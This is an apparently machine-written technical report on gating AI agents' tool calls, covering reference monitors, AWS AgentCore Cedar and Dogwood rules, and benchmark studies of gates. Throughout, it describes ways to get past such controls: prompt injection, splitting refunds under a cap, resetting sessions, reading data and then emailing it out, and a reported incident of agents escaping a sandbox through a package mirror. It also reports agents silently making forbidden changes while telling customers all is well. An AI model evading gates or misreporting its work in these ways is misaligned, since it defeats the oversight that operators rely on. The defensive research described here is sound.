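# Tool gating and policy manifolds: restricting which actions an AI agent can carry out

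## How an AI agent acts and where its actions can be restricted

Tool gating means checking each action that an AI agent proposes before the action takes effect. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools such as a command shell, a database or a payment service. The model itself produces only text, but its tools can act on that text by deleting files or transferring money, so developers want software to be able to stop a bad request. A related approach limits the agent in advance to a set of permitted actions, which some authors call a constraint manifold or a policy manifold. Both approaches control what an agent does, but they can still let through a permitted action that the agent chose for bad reasons.

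For example, an online shop's support agent might have three tools: read_order looks up an order, issue_refund(order, amount) pays money back, and send_email writes to the customer. The shop's one rule is that no single refund may exceed 200 dollars.

### The agent loop

*How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, describes the cycle by which a model uses tools. The developer's program sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form its arguments must take. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one named tool with given arguments. The model "never runs anything on its own", so the program reads the request, runs the matching code and sends back the result. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

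Suppose a customer reports that a 260-dollar lamp arrived broken. The model writes a call to read_order, and the shop's program looks up order A-117 and returns the price and the delivery date. The model then writes issue_refund(A-117, 260). This call is a short piece of structured text, and no money moves until the shop's program acts on it. A gate is a check outside the agent, made before the program acts, that allows the call, refuses it or passes it to someone else to decide.

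Every result goes back into the text the model works from. Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how OpenAI's coding agent Codex appends each call and its output to the prompt for the next step, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it answers the user. The recorded sequence of messages, calls and results is called the trace. Because the model reads all of it, anyone who can put text into an order note or an incoming email can try to redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

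Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the developer normally receives the request and the result together. A gate in the developer's program therefore can't block these calls before they run.

### Two meanings of "policy"

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It is written π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies this notation to language models, where the prompt is the situation and the model supplies the probabilities. *Agentic Scene Policies* (2025), a paper on robots, defines a tool-using agent's action as a tool together with its arguments. Refunds of 260 dollars and 200 dollars on the same order are therefore different actions, and π might give the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.1. These probabilities result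 from the model's training and the prompt at that step.

Security engineers also use "policy" for written rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documents a product in which a company specifies, outside the agent's code, which tools an agent may call and under what conditions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses "policy" for a function, also outside the agent, that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. From here on, "policy" means π, and "rules" means the written or coded kind.

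### The allowed set

A rule of the simplest sort is a function c(s, a) that returns 1 if action a complies in situation s and 0 if it does not. The shop's cap returns 0 for any issue_refund call with an amount above 200 and 1 for everything else, including every email. With k rules, the allowed set in situation s is

A_allowed(s) = { a : c₁(s, a) = 1, c₂(s, a) = 1, …, cₖ(s, a) = 1 }.

An action that fails even one rule is excluded. The set of allowed actions also changes as the agent works. If the shop added a rule that the agent must read an order before refunding it, the 150-dollar refund would be forbidden at the first step and allowed at the second, once the agent had read the order.

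*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition for a system that derives rules from an agent's past failures, and describes two ways to enforce it. If the agent picks from a finite list, the program can remove forbidden actions before the choice. If the agent writes its calls freely, the program rejects a forbidden call afterwards and returns a message. Suppose π assigns probability 0.6 to the forbidden 260-dollar refund. With rejection, the model still writes the call six times in ten, but no refund is issued and the model gets another turn after seeing the refusal. Removing the call beforehand shifts the 0.6 onto allowed actions, and no refusal appears in the conversation.

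"Policy manifold" has no settled meaning. *Learning Parameterized Skills* (2012), a paper on robot learning, used the phrase for the surface on which the policies for related tasks lie. Its policies had 37 parameters but lay on a two-dimensional surface because the tasks varied in two ways. In *Policy Manifold Search for Improving Diversity-based Neuroevolution* (2020), the manifold is a region of parameter space where useful policies concentrate. Neither paper uses the manifold to forbid actions. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) is closer to this report's subject because its "constraint manifold" is the set of actions that pass every safety check. This set need not be a smooth surface of the kind mathematicians and roboticists call a manifold. Below, "policy manifold" loosely means the region to which an agent's policy is confined.

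### Four places to restrict an action

Putting the refund cap in the model's instructions is easy but does not enforce it. An instruction changes π, and as Kaptein and colleagues observe, no mechanism then stops the agent if it proposes the forbidden action anyway. Zhao and colleagues compared instructions with a gate in two simulated environments. They drew rules from the same evidence of past failures and either wrote them into the prompt as lessons or compiled them into a gate. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, the agent broke a rule in 70% of episodes both with and without the added lessons, and in 0% with the gate. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the gate reduced violations from 40% to 1%. The researchers counted violations with the same check that did the blocking, so rates near zero are expected. The 70% violation rate despite correct written lessons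 is more informative, as are the rises in task score of 10.1 and 8.0 points, which show that the gate did not simply stop the agent from working.

Developers still rely on asking the model to follow some constraints. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 5,017 constraints in the source code of agentic systems and found that programs enforce 78% of them in code. But 67% of the constraints that apply at the prompt are only requests that the program never verifies. Ordinary code could have checked 268 of these requests, such as limits on the length of a list.

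Enforcement can begin with the list of tools the model receives. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites tests of a proxy that filters this list for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. The rate of unauthorised calls was 48.5–68.5% when the model was only instructed not to make them, 4.0–37.0% when the prompt listed the permitted tools, and 0% when the proxy removed the other tools. A model can still write the name of a tool it was never shown, through its own error or prompt injection, so *KAIJU* (2026), a design for running agents, adds a second check that rejects such names. Filtering is also coarse, since the shop cannot remove issue_refund without ending all refunds.

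Restrictions can also apply while the model generates text. Language models produce text in small units called tokens, and token masking prevents a model from producing certain tokens by setting their probability to zero. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists this kind of constrained generation as a way to make calls conform to the required format, but warns that a call's format, meaning and permissions can fail independently. For example, a call for a 260-dollar refund can be correctly formatted even if the refund is not permitted. Other researchers therefore build the rules into generation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) does this for rules about the order of calls. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) does it for rules attached to the user's task, so that an agent can share a document with the intended colleague but cannot make it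 public. This approach requires control over the step at which the model picks its tokens.

The gate proper acts after the model has written a call and before the call runs. In *KAIJU* three conditions must all hold, and the program tests the cheapest first:

- the tool is on the permitted list;
- the call's impact, expressed as a whole number, exceeds neither the ceiling for the present task nor the cap for that tool;
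- an external service returns "allow" for this user and these arguments.

No language model takes part in the decision. A shell capped at impact 1 can run diagnostic commands but cannot destroy anything. The refund cap belongs here too, since the call contains the amount and the check just compares two numbers.

Such a gate receives the call as written, which may not show everything the call will do. For example, a call to "run the test suite" might start a script that copies a password file. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor at the boundary where data enters and leaves the agent's environment, partly because a monitor at the point of tool dispatch covers only the actions that an agent declares.

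The last place to restrict an agent's actions is the environment where they run. A sandbox is an execution environment whose operating system limits access to files, the network and processes, regardless of what the agent requests. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that these limits hold even when the rules have authorised the action. *AgentBouncer* (2026) provides finer control by intercepting system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, so it can block copying of the password file while the tests continue. For the shop, the equivalent is a payment account that rejects any transfer above 200 dollars made with the agent's credentials.

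Restrictions in the environment also have gaps. *Subjects, Not Authors* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, denied direct internet access during an evaluation, used a permitted mirror of software packages to communicate with one another. They then exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror and in Hugging Face's systems to reach that company's production infrastructure.

### Allow, refuse or ask

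A gate that can only allow or refuse actions has to make some mistakes, because whether an action is legitimate often depends on where information came from and what the user intended. *Kairos* argues that nobody can specify the user's intent in advance. A strict gate blocks some harmless actions (the share it blocks is its false-positive rate), and a lax gate allows some dangerous ones (the share it allows is its false-negative rate).

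The usual solution is to ask a person. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an administrator can set a tool to "Always Ask", which pauses execution and shows the user a card with the tool's name, a description of the action and buttons to approve or reject it. If the user rejects the call, the agent receives a signal and may try something else or stop. Kaptein and colleagues consider human approval valuable but easy to overrate. A fleet of agents can generate more requests than people can review with care, and a reviewer facing pages of context under time pressure may approve by reflex. The violation may also have happened several steps before the agent asks for approval.

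Responses to a broken rule can also vary in strictness. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, defines four. The strictest blocks the call and ends the run. The second blocks the call and returns an error so that the agent can correct itself. The third blocks the call with a warning but executes it if the model immediately repeats it exactly, so the shop's agent would get its 260-dollar refund by making the same call twice in a row. The mildest only logs the violation.

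An agent can still try another route after the gate blocks a call. If the gate refuses a 260-dollar refund, the agent can issue two refunds of 130 dollars, each within the cap. Kaptein and colleagues give a more serious example. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless on their own, but if the agent reads the database and then emails someone outside the company, the email may contain the data. A rule that checks one call at a time cannot catch either case.

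### Reference monitors and complete mediation

The ideas behind gates are more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by users with different security clearances. Earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine, but these computers also had to be protected from malicious users with legitimate access who could write and run programs. A coding agent under prompt injection poses a similar threat. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, invoked every time, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

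Anderson then assessed a real system, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended this check while it handled input and output for the user, so the check did not always apply. The operating system itself could be considered the monitor, but its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to test exhaustively. Several teams had also already broken into the system, so it was not tamperproof.

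The second requirement is still called complete mediation, the name Saltzer and Schroeder gave it in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. For an agent, every action must go through this check. Current products do not always meet that standard. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

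The other two requirements are just as demanding for agents. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to write code can in principle bypass checks that run inside its own process, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly calls for enforcement by something independent of the agent. Size is a problem when a language model makes the decisions, because nobody can test one completely. *AgentBouncer* intercepts system calls before they execute, as a reference monitor does, but it leaves requests outside a prepared profile to a language model. It also stores the model's decisions for the rest of the run and can extend a permission for one resource to everything under the same parent. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about storing decisions in this way, because a remembered permission can outlast the authority behind it.

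They also held that a system should refuse by default and list what it permits. When a gate crashes or meets a case that no rule covers, it fails closed if the call does not run and fails open if it does. Suppose the model writes the amount as the words "two hundred and sixty". A rule that refuses any number above 200 finds no number and lets the call through, while a rule that allows only numbers up to 200 refuses it. A wrongly refused call annoys a customer and is noticed quickly, but a wrongly allowed one may go unnoticed for months. The drawback of failing closed is that the shop can't pay any refunds while the gate is down.

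A gate that met all these requirements would still enforce only the rules it was given. The shop capped each refund but set no limit per order, so even a flawless gate would allow both halves of the 260 dollars. *Agenra* (2026) presents a rule language for agents, with formal proofs for the language's core, but assumes that the application supplies correct rules and that nobody can modify the monitor or the path by which calls reach it.

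## Written rules enforced at a gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of services from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, for running agents and connecting them to tools. Its Policy in AgentCore component is a gate that runs on a server outside the agent's program and checks each tool call against written rules. The component became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

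### One refund through the gateway

Suppose the online shop puts its three tools behind an AgentCore gateway, a server that receives the agent's calls and passes them to the tools. The shop's staff store their rules in a rule engine and attach the engine to the gateway.

According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the agent's program gets its list of tools from the gateway. When the model writes a call, the program sends the gateway the tool's name, the arguments and an access token that identifies the caller. The engine checks this request against the rules. If the engine allows the call, the gateway runs the tool and returns the result. If the engine refuses, the tool does not run, and the program receives the error "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", followed by a short reason.

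### The refund cap as a Cedar rule

The shop can write its rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. Every Cedar rule starts with `permit` or `forbid` and then specifies a principal (who is making the request), an action (here, the tool) and a resource (here, the gateway). A rule can also have conditions, and it applies only if those after `when` are true and those after `unless` are false. The conditions can use the call's arguments and the details about the caller in the access token.

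With a shortened gateway name, the shop's cap looks like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

The first line inside the brackets covers any caller who has logged in with an access token. The last line reads the amount from the call.

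According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine refuses a call if any `forbid` rule matches. Otherwise, it allows the call if at least one `permit` rule matches and refuses it if none does. The engine therefore allows a 180-dollar refund, which satisfies the condition above. It refuses a 250-dollar refund, which does not satisfy the condition, because no other rule permits it. For the same reason, the agent can't use read_order or send_email unless the shop also writes `permit` rules for them.

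A cap written only as a `permit` is easy to undo by accident. If a colleague later adds a second rule that permits refunds up to 500 dollars but forgets to limit it to managers, the 250-dollar refund matches that `permit` and the engine allows it. A rule that forbids refunds above 200 dollars would prevent this, because a matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`.

| Rules in the engine | 180-dollar refund | 250-dollar refund |
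|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | Refused |
| Permit up to 200 | Allowed | Refused |
| Permit up to 200; permit up to 500 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Permit up to 200; permit up to 500; forbid above 200 | Allowed | Refused |

The same Cedar rules always give the same verdict on the same request, regardless of the order of the rules. But the engine applies each rule exactly as written, including any mistakes. For example, AWS's documentation describes a limit of "$500 or less" but gives a rule with `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly 500 dollars. Similarly, if the shop's refund tool counted in cents, the shop's rule above would refuse any refund over two dollars.

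### Why an argument in the prompt does not change the verdict

Suppose the customer claims by email that the store manager has suspended the cap for this order. The claim may lead the model to write a call for a 250-dollar refund. The engine receives only the caller's identity, the tool, the gateway and the arguments, not the email or the model's reasoning. It still denies the call because the refund exceeds the 200-dollar cap.

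AWS makes this case in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, where it advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor. An ordinary `if` statement in the agent's program would also resist the email. AWS accepts that such checks are more robust than instructions to the model, but argues that they become hard to audit when scattered across many tools. A separate gateway puts the rules in one place, and an agent can't remove them by editing its own program.

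The email can still influence the arguments. A persuaded model could request 180 dollars for a cushion that cost 20, and the engine would allow it because the rule checks only the amount. AWS distinguishes between details in the access token, which the model can't alter, and arguments, which the model writes. One of AWS's own example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date from the arguments. A model that supplied a later date, by mistake or because of instructions in an email, would get past the rule.

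Some rules also use Guardrails, AWS's content filters, which can, for instance, score text for signs of a prompt attack. A rule can compare such a score with a threshold. The wording of the text can then affect the verdict, which doesn't happen with a numerical cap.

### Drafting rules from plain English

Staff who do not know Cedar can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. The English must be nearly as exact as the code. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against phrases such as "when the amount is reasonable", and against conditions of the form "A or B and C", which can be read in two ways.

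The drafts then go through two automated checks. The first compares each draft with a schema, a list of the gateway's tools and their arguments, and rejects any draft that refers to a tool or argument not on the list. The second uses a program called Cedar Analysis, which turns the draft into a mathematical formula and looks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer to be in both the Gold and the Platinum tier, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". The rule looks plausible but can never permit a refund. The language model then uses the findings to revise the draft.

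Cedar Analysis can also examine a whole set of rules. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under 100 dollars for Gold customers and another forbids refunds under 500 dollars for Gold and Platinum customers. The first rule has no effect, because the second forbids every refund the first permits. Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a rule set. In AWS's example, adding a condition to an exception narrows the exception and so allows more discounts, although the edit appears to make the rules stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rules refused a bulk discount now gets one.

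These further checks are optional when staff add a rule directly. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes a strict mode, which rejects a rule if the analysis finds a problem, and a mode that runs only the schema check.

Neither mode can detect a rule that is consistent but wrong. If someone typed 2,000 instead of 200, the rule would still name a real tool, permit some refunds and refuse others, so it would pass. AWS says that feedback from Cedar Analysis significantly improves the accuracy of drafts, but gives no figure. According to *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS returns each draft alongside the sentence it came from and leaves the owner of the original document to judge whether the draft has the intended meaning. Staff can also run a rule in log-only mode, which records verdicts without enforcing them. AWS's reference page for the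 drafting command, *start-policy-generation*, recommends doing this before a draft goes into production.

Some requirements cannot be turned into rules. AWS's example is an instruction that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest and use sound professional judgment. The instruction names no tool, argument or caller, so the engine has nothing to compare. AWS assigns such requirements to the agent's instructions, training and evaluations. The drafting system tries to set these sentences aside before translation, because a forced translation could pass every check but enforce something other than the original requirement. It also sets aside requests to change a call, such as removing a Social Security number from a note, because the engine can only allow or refuse a call.

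### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so the cap still allows two refunds of 130 dollars on the same order. AWS has since released Dogwood, a language that accepts every valid Cedar rule and adds conditions on what the agent did earlier in the session. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AgentCore already supports it.

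The engine keeps a history of each session's calls and their outcomes. With Dogwood, the shop could forbid a refund if it would bring the total requested for that order in the past 24 hours above 200 dollars. The first 130-dollar refund would pass, but the engine would refuse the second because it would bring the total to 260. Dogwood can also restrict an argument based on an earlier result. One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has already looked up, so the model can't make up an account number.

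Such rules are easy to get wrong because a single word can change what they allow. InfoQ describes a 5,000-dollar cap and an agent that requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it allows all three, because none has completed yet. If it adds up requested transfers, it refuses the third.

AWS's descriptions are also inconsistent about whether a refused request counts towards a total. In the reference documentation, refused calls are recorded separately as errors, but according to the post on drafting Dogwood rules, every attempt counts. Suppose the engine refuses the shop's agent a second 130-dollar refund, and the agent then requests 60 dollars. If refused requests count, the total is 320 dollars and the engine refuses again; otherwise the total is 190 dollars and the refund goes through. The shop would need to test this before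 relying on the rule.

The application that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. AWS therefore warns that a limit on the number of calls is "not a security control against a determined caller". Its *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends one session per conversation for most uses, which would let the shop's customer get the second 130 dollars by opening another chat. Keeping one identifier per customer would prevent this for only a day, because conditions can use only the last 24 hours of history, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

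One of Cedar's main advantages is that automated reasoning tools can analyse its rules, but InfoQ notes that these tools do not support Dogwood's conditions on earlier calls. Staff therefore get less help with the rules that are hardest to write correctly.

### Actions that do not go through the gateway

Even correct rules apply only to traffic that goes through the gateway. If the shop's agent also had a shell and the password for the payment service, it could request a refund directly, and the engine would never check the request. The shop has to provide complete mediation itself, by keeping such credentials away from the agent and blocking other routes to the service.

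The engine evaluates calls to MCP tools, but it does not check requests for the resources, such as files, that MCP servers can also offer. The gateway always lets the agent list and read these. If the shop published its customer list as a resource, no rule in the engine could keep the agent from reading it.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

GitLab, a software development platform, takes a simpler approach in which administrators choose one of three settings for each agent tool. "Always Allow" runs the tool without asking, "Always Ask" waits for the user's approval, and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent. By default, tools that only read information run without approval, while tools that write or delete require it. A project's administrator can apply stricter settings than the parent group's, but not looser ones. If GitLab keeps failing to determine which settings apply, the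 agent receives no tools.

These settings apply to a whole tool, so the shop could not use them to single out refunds above 200 dollars. AgentCore can do that, and it can also hide tools. When the agent asks for the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would refuse regardless of the arguments. It keeps issue_refund on the list because the engine would allow some refunds.

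Hiding a tool affects the agent's plan from the start. The agent does not waste a turn on a call that must fail, and it has no refusal to work around by splitting a refund into smaller ones. But it also has less information. An agent whose refund call is refused can tell the customer that a manager must approve the refund. One that has never seen the refund tool may say that the shop does not give refunds, unless its instructions explain otherwise.

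Prompt injection can supply the name of a hidden tool, so a model may try to call it despite AWS's claim that a model can't attempt to use a tool that it does not know exists. AgentCore and GitLab both have a further check besides shortening the list of tools shown to the model. AgentCore evaluates each call separately, and GitLab returns an error if the agent's plan requires a denied tool.

Refusals also help the people who supervise the agent. AgentCore logs the engine's decisions, so a series of refused 250-dollar refunds would show the shop's staff that something was pushing the agent to issue them. If the shop hid the refund tool instead, the same emails might persuade the model just as well, but the model would probably make no call for the gateway to log.

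## Hard-coded checks on customer-service agents

Three research teams have used τ²-bench to measure how agents perform with a gate in front of their tools. The benchmark simulates customer service at an airline, a retailer and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. The agent receives the company's rules as a document and has tools that read and change a database. It passes a task only if the database ends in the correct state and the customer has received the required information.

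τ²-bench and its predecessor, τ-bench, also measure consistency. Their measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. An agent that solves every task half the time has a pass^1 of 50% but a pass^5 of only about 3%.

### Forbidden changes that raise no error

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks, where some tools carry out any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for instance, may check only that the reservation exists. The conditions for cancelling (fare class, time since booking, insurance, and whether the passenger has flown part of the trip) appear only in the document the model is supposed to follow. If the model cancels a non-refundable ticket anyway, the tool reports success, and the agent may tell the customer that everything is in order.

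With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. The agent has no reason to reconsider, and an operator who reads the trace sees what looks like a successful session. Reddy and colleagues treat such a task as beyond repair, because the final database no longer matches the correct one. A gate that blocks the cancellation leaves the agent able to complete the task, so enforcing the rules can raise task success as well as compliance.

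Their gate is a short function in ordinary code:

g(tool_name, args, db_state) → {allow, reject}

The gate receives the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database. It can't write to the database, and it calls no language model. Unlike a cap on refunds, which needs only the tool call, the gate also uses the database. To decide on a cancellation, it reads the fare and booking time directly from the reservation record.

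The researchers wrote four such gates and later audited their refusals and those of a fifth candidate they had left out of the main set. They counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution does not make the call either.

| Gate | What it blocks | Refusals | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancellation_eligibility | Cancellations that the airline's conditions exclude | 161 | 161 |
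| must_read_before_write | Changes to a record that the agent has not read | 90 | 70 |
| baggage_allowance | Wrong charges for free bags, and removal of bags | 42 | 2 |
| passenger_count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The gates run in order, and the model receives the reason for the first refusal. Reddy and colleagues made the gates fail open so that a bug would not block legitimate work, but a gate that crashes no longer prevents the silent failure it was meant to stop.

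### What the airline gates achieved

The agent attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times. Success rose from 29.6% without the gates to 42.0% with them, and a repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain (30.8% to 43.1%). The share of tasks solved in all five attempts (pass^5) rose more, from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Success on the other 24 tasks also rose slightly, but chance could explain the difference.

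Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. It made the most refusals, and none of them were wrong. It was also the only one of the five candidate gates whose removal lowered the success rate; removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. But removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by only 2 points, compared with a total gain of 12, so this test is better evidence for the ranking of the gates than for the claim that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain.

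The gate made a large difference on one task, in which the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the airline's rules forbid. Across several models and settings, agents with the gate solved the task in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without it solved it in at most 1 of 16. Repeating the rule in the prompt would probably not have helped, since the model already had the rule and its error was about the facts.

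An agent may still fail to find the right action after a gate blocks the wrong one. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Gates also help little when the tools check their own conditions, as the benchmark's retail tools do. On eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 with a set of retail gates.

The stronger gpt-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues call this result only suggestive because they did not repeat it and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. They wrote the gates from the airline's rules and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the results don't show how the gates would perform on new tasks.

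A refusal also gives the model a chance to reconsider, which might help even if the gate's verdict were worthless. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests this with JevAct, a gate that combines coded checks with a model's judgments and sends doubtful calls back for revision. With GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, success was 50% without the gate and 68% with the coded checks alone. When the gate sent every change back once, whether or not it was sound, success stayed at 50%. These figures come from one attempt per task. In a separate comparison with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, sending everything back once helped as much as the full gate, so for some agents the chance to reconsider may account for the benefit.

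### Rules with a machine-checked proof

A gate written in ordinary code can contain bugs of its own. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote theirs in Lean 4, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs and check them. A LEANGUARD rule set contains permits, requirements and forbids, and the gate decides as follows:

allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

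The first and third conditions work as in Cedar. Requirements add obligations that no permit can override, such as getting the customer's confirmation, and they can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent has looked up the order. The last condition makes the gate fail closed. Suppose a rule allows a call if the order has not yet shipped, but the shipping field is missing. LEANGUARD refuses the call, whereas a poorly designed evaluator could treat the missing field as "not shipped" and allow it.

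The team also defined the meaning of the rule language separately in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. They proved that the running program allows a call only if the call satisfies this definition. Lean checks the proof once, when the developers build the rules, so individual calls need no proof.

The experiment used 278 tasks from all three τ²-bench domains and a gate with 45 rules, written in 583 lines of Lean. Five open-weight Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted each task once without the gate, once with the gate returning only a notice that the call had not run, and once with the gate returning the reason for each refusal.

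Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 sessions. With the gate they made none, which is expected because the same rules were used to block calls and to count violations. The figure of 33 is an undercount because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers in ungated sessions had consented. The gate stopped 1,702 calls in the 2,780 gated sessions, but many of these would have done no harm. In 534 cases, the agent tried to use a tool it had no permit for, usually one on the customer's own phone.

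| Task success, all five models | No gate | Refusal only | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall loss of 3.8 points is statistically significant when refusals come without explanations, but the 1.8-point loss with explanations is not. Nearly all of the loss is in retail. One possible cause is a rule that lets an agent modify each order only once. This rule is stricter than the benchmark's own rules and contributed to 158 of the stopped calls, but no run isolates its effect.

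These agents gained much less from a gate than gpt-4o-mini did. That is plausible because the replay detected a forbidden change in only 2% of their ungated sessions, so there were few task failures for a gate to prevent.

Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD against prompt injection on a second benchmark, DTap. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the sessions were read-only, and the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom domain is a fairer test because its legitimate tasks seldom need to change anything. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%. Across all domains, 289 attacks still succeeded, but the gate allowed no call that changed data in any of them. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount, which a gate on tool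 calls can't stop.

### What the agent does after a refusal

LEANGUARD's explanation lists the rules that a blocked call failed and adds a hint in plain English, such as suggesting that the agent ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Agents often repeat a call that is refused without an explanation. Explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. They also raised the number of refused actions that an agent later carried out properly from 34 (5.5% of the distinct actions refused) to 48 (9.1%).

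Four of the five models had success rates 2.2 to 5.8 points higher with explanations than with bare refusals. Across all five, the difference was 2 points, which could be due to chance. The largest model did worse with explanations. But in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare refusals, it never received a refusal in the version with explanations, so the explanations can't have caused those failures.

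Even with explanations, agents recovered fewer than one in ten refused actions. Some of the others had no permitted version. Of the 1,613 refusals under the rules, 191 were for something the agent had already done and 153 were for something the rules never allow. Other refused actions needed a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval.

In 252 refusals, the only problem was the value of an argument. Lean can search for a correction in these cases without using the model. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. The search tries nearby calls from a finite list and returns one, such as spending 40, with a proof that the rules allow it. It found a correction for 88 of the 252 refusals, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Of these 88 corrections, 64 redirected a refund to the order's original payment method.

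The researchers ran this search on recorded sessions, so no agent received a correction. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This difference is encouraging, but an agent that finds the right correction may also be handling the rest of the task better. The proof shows only that the rules allow the new call. A customer who wanted the refund on another card might prefer to discuss it first, and the developers have to specify which edits still count as what the customer asked for.

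### Compiling the company's document into checks

People did much of the translation in both experiments. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand, and Sankar and colleagues corrected a language model's drafts. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automated most of the work with a compiler, a program that turns the company's document into rules for a gate.

A person first prepares a fixed list of conditions that the gate can evaluate, such as "the cabin is basic economy", with code for each. The compiler then works in four steps:

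1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition on the list and to the tools that it should restrict. It does this five times, and a majority vote decides which matches survive.
3. Ordinary code checks whether each candidate rule can work with the tools that exist.
4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

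The airline's document produced 79 candidates, and 10 rules after the compiler merged duplicates. The retailer's produced 53 candidates and 5 rules. The third step repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones for structural faults. In retail, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer at the start into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have started. In the airline domain, a rule about confirming changes also covered eight tools that only read or calculate, so the agent would have needed the customer's approval to look up a flight.

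To test how much the checks mattered, Yu and colleagues switched them all off and compiled a separate batch of candidates. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistakes, so a better translator does not remove the need for the checks.

### Facts that the agent cannot supply

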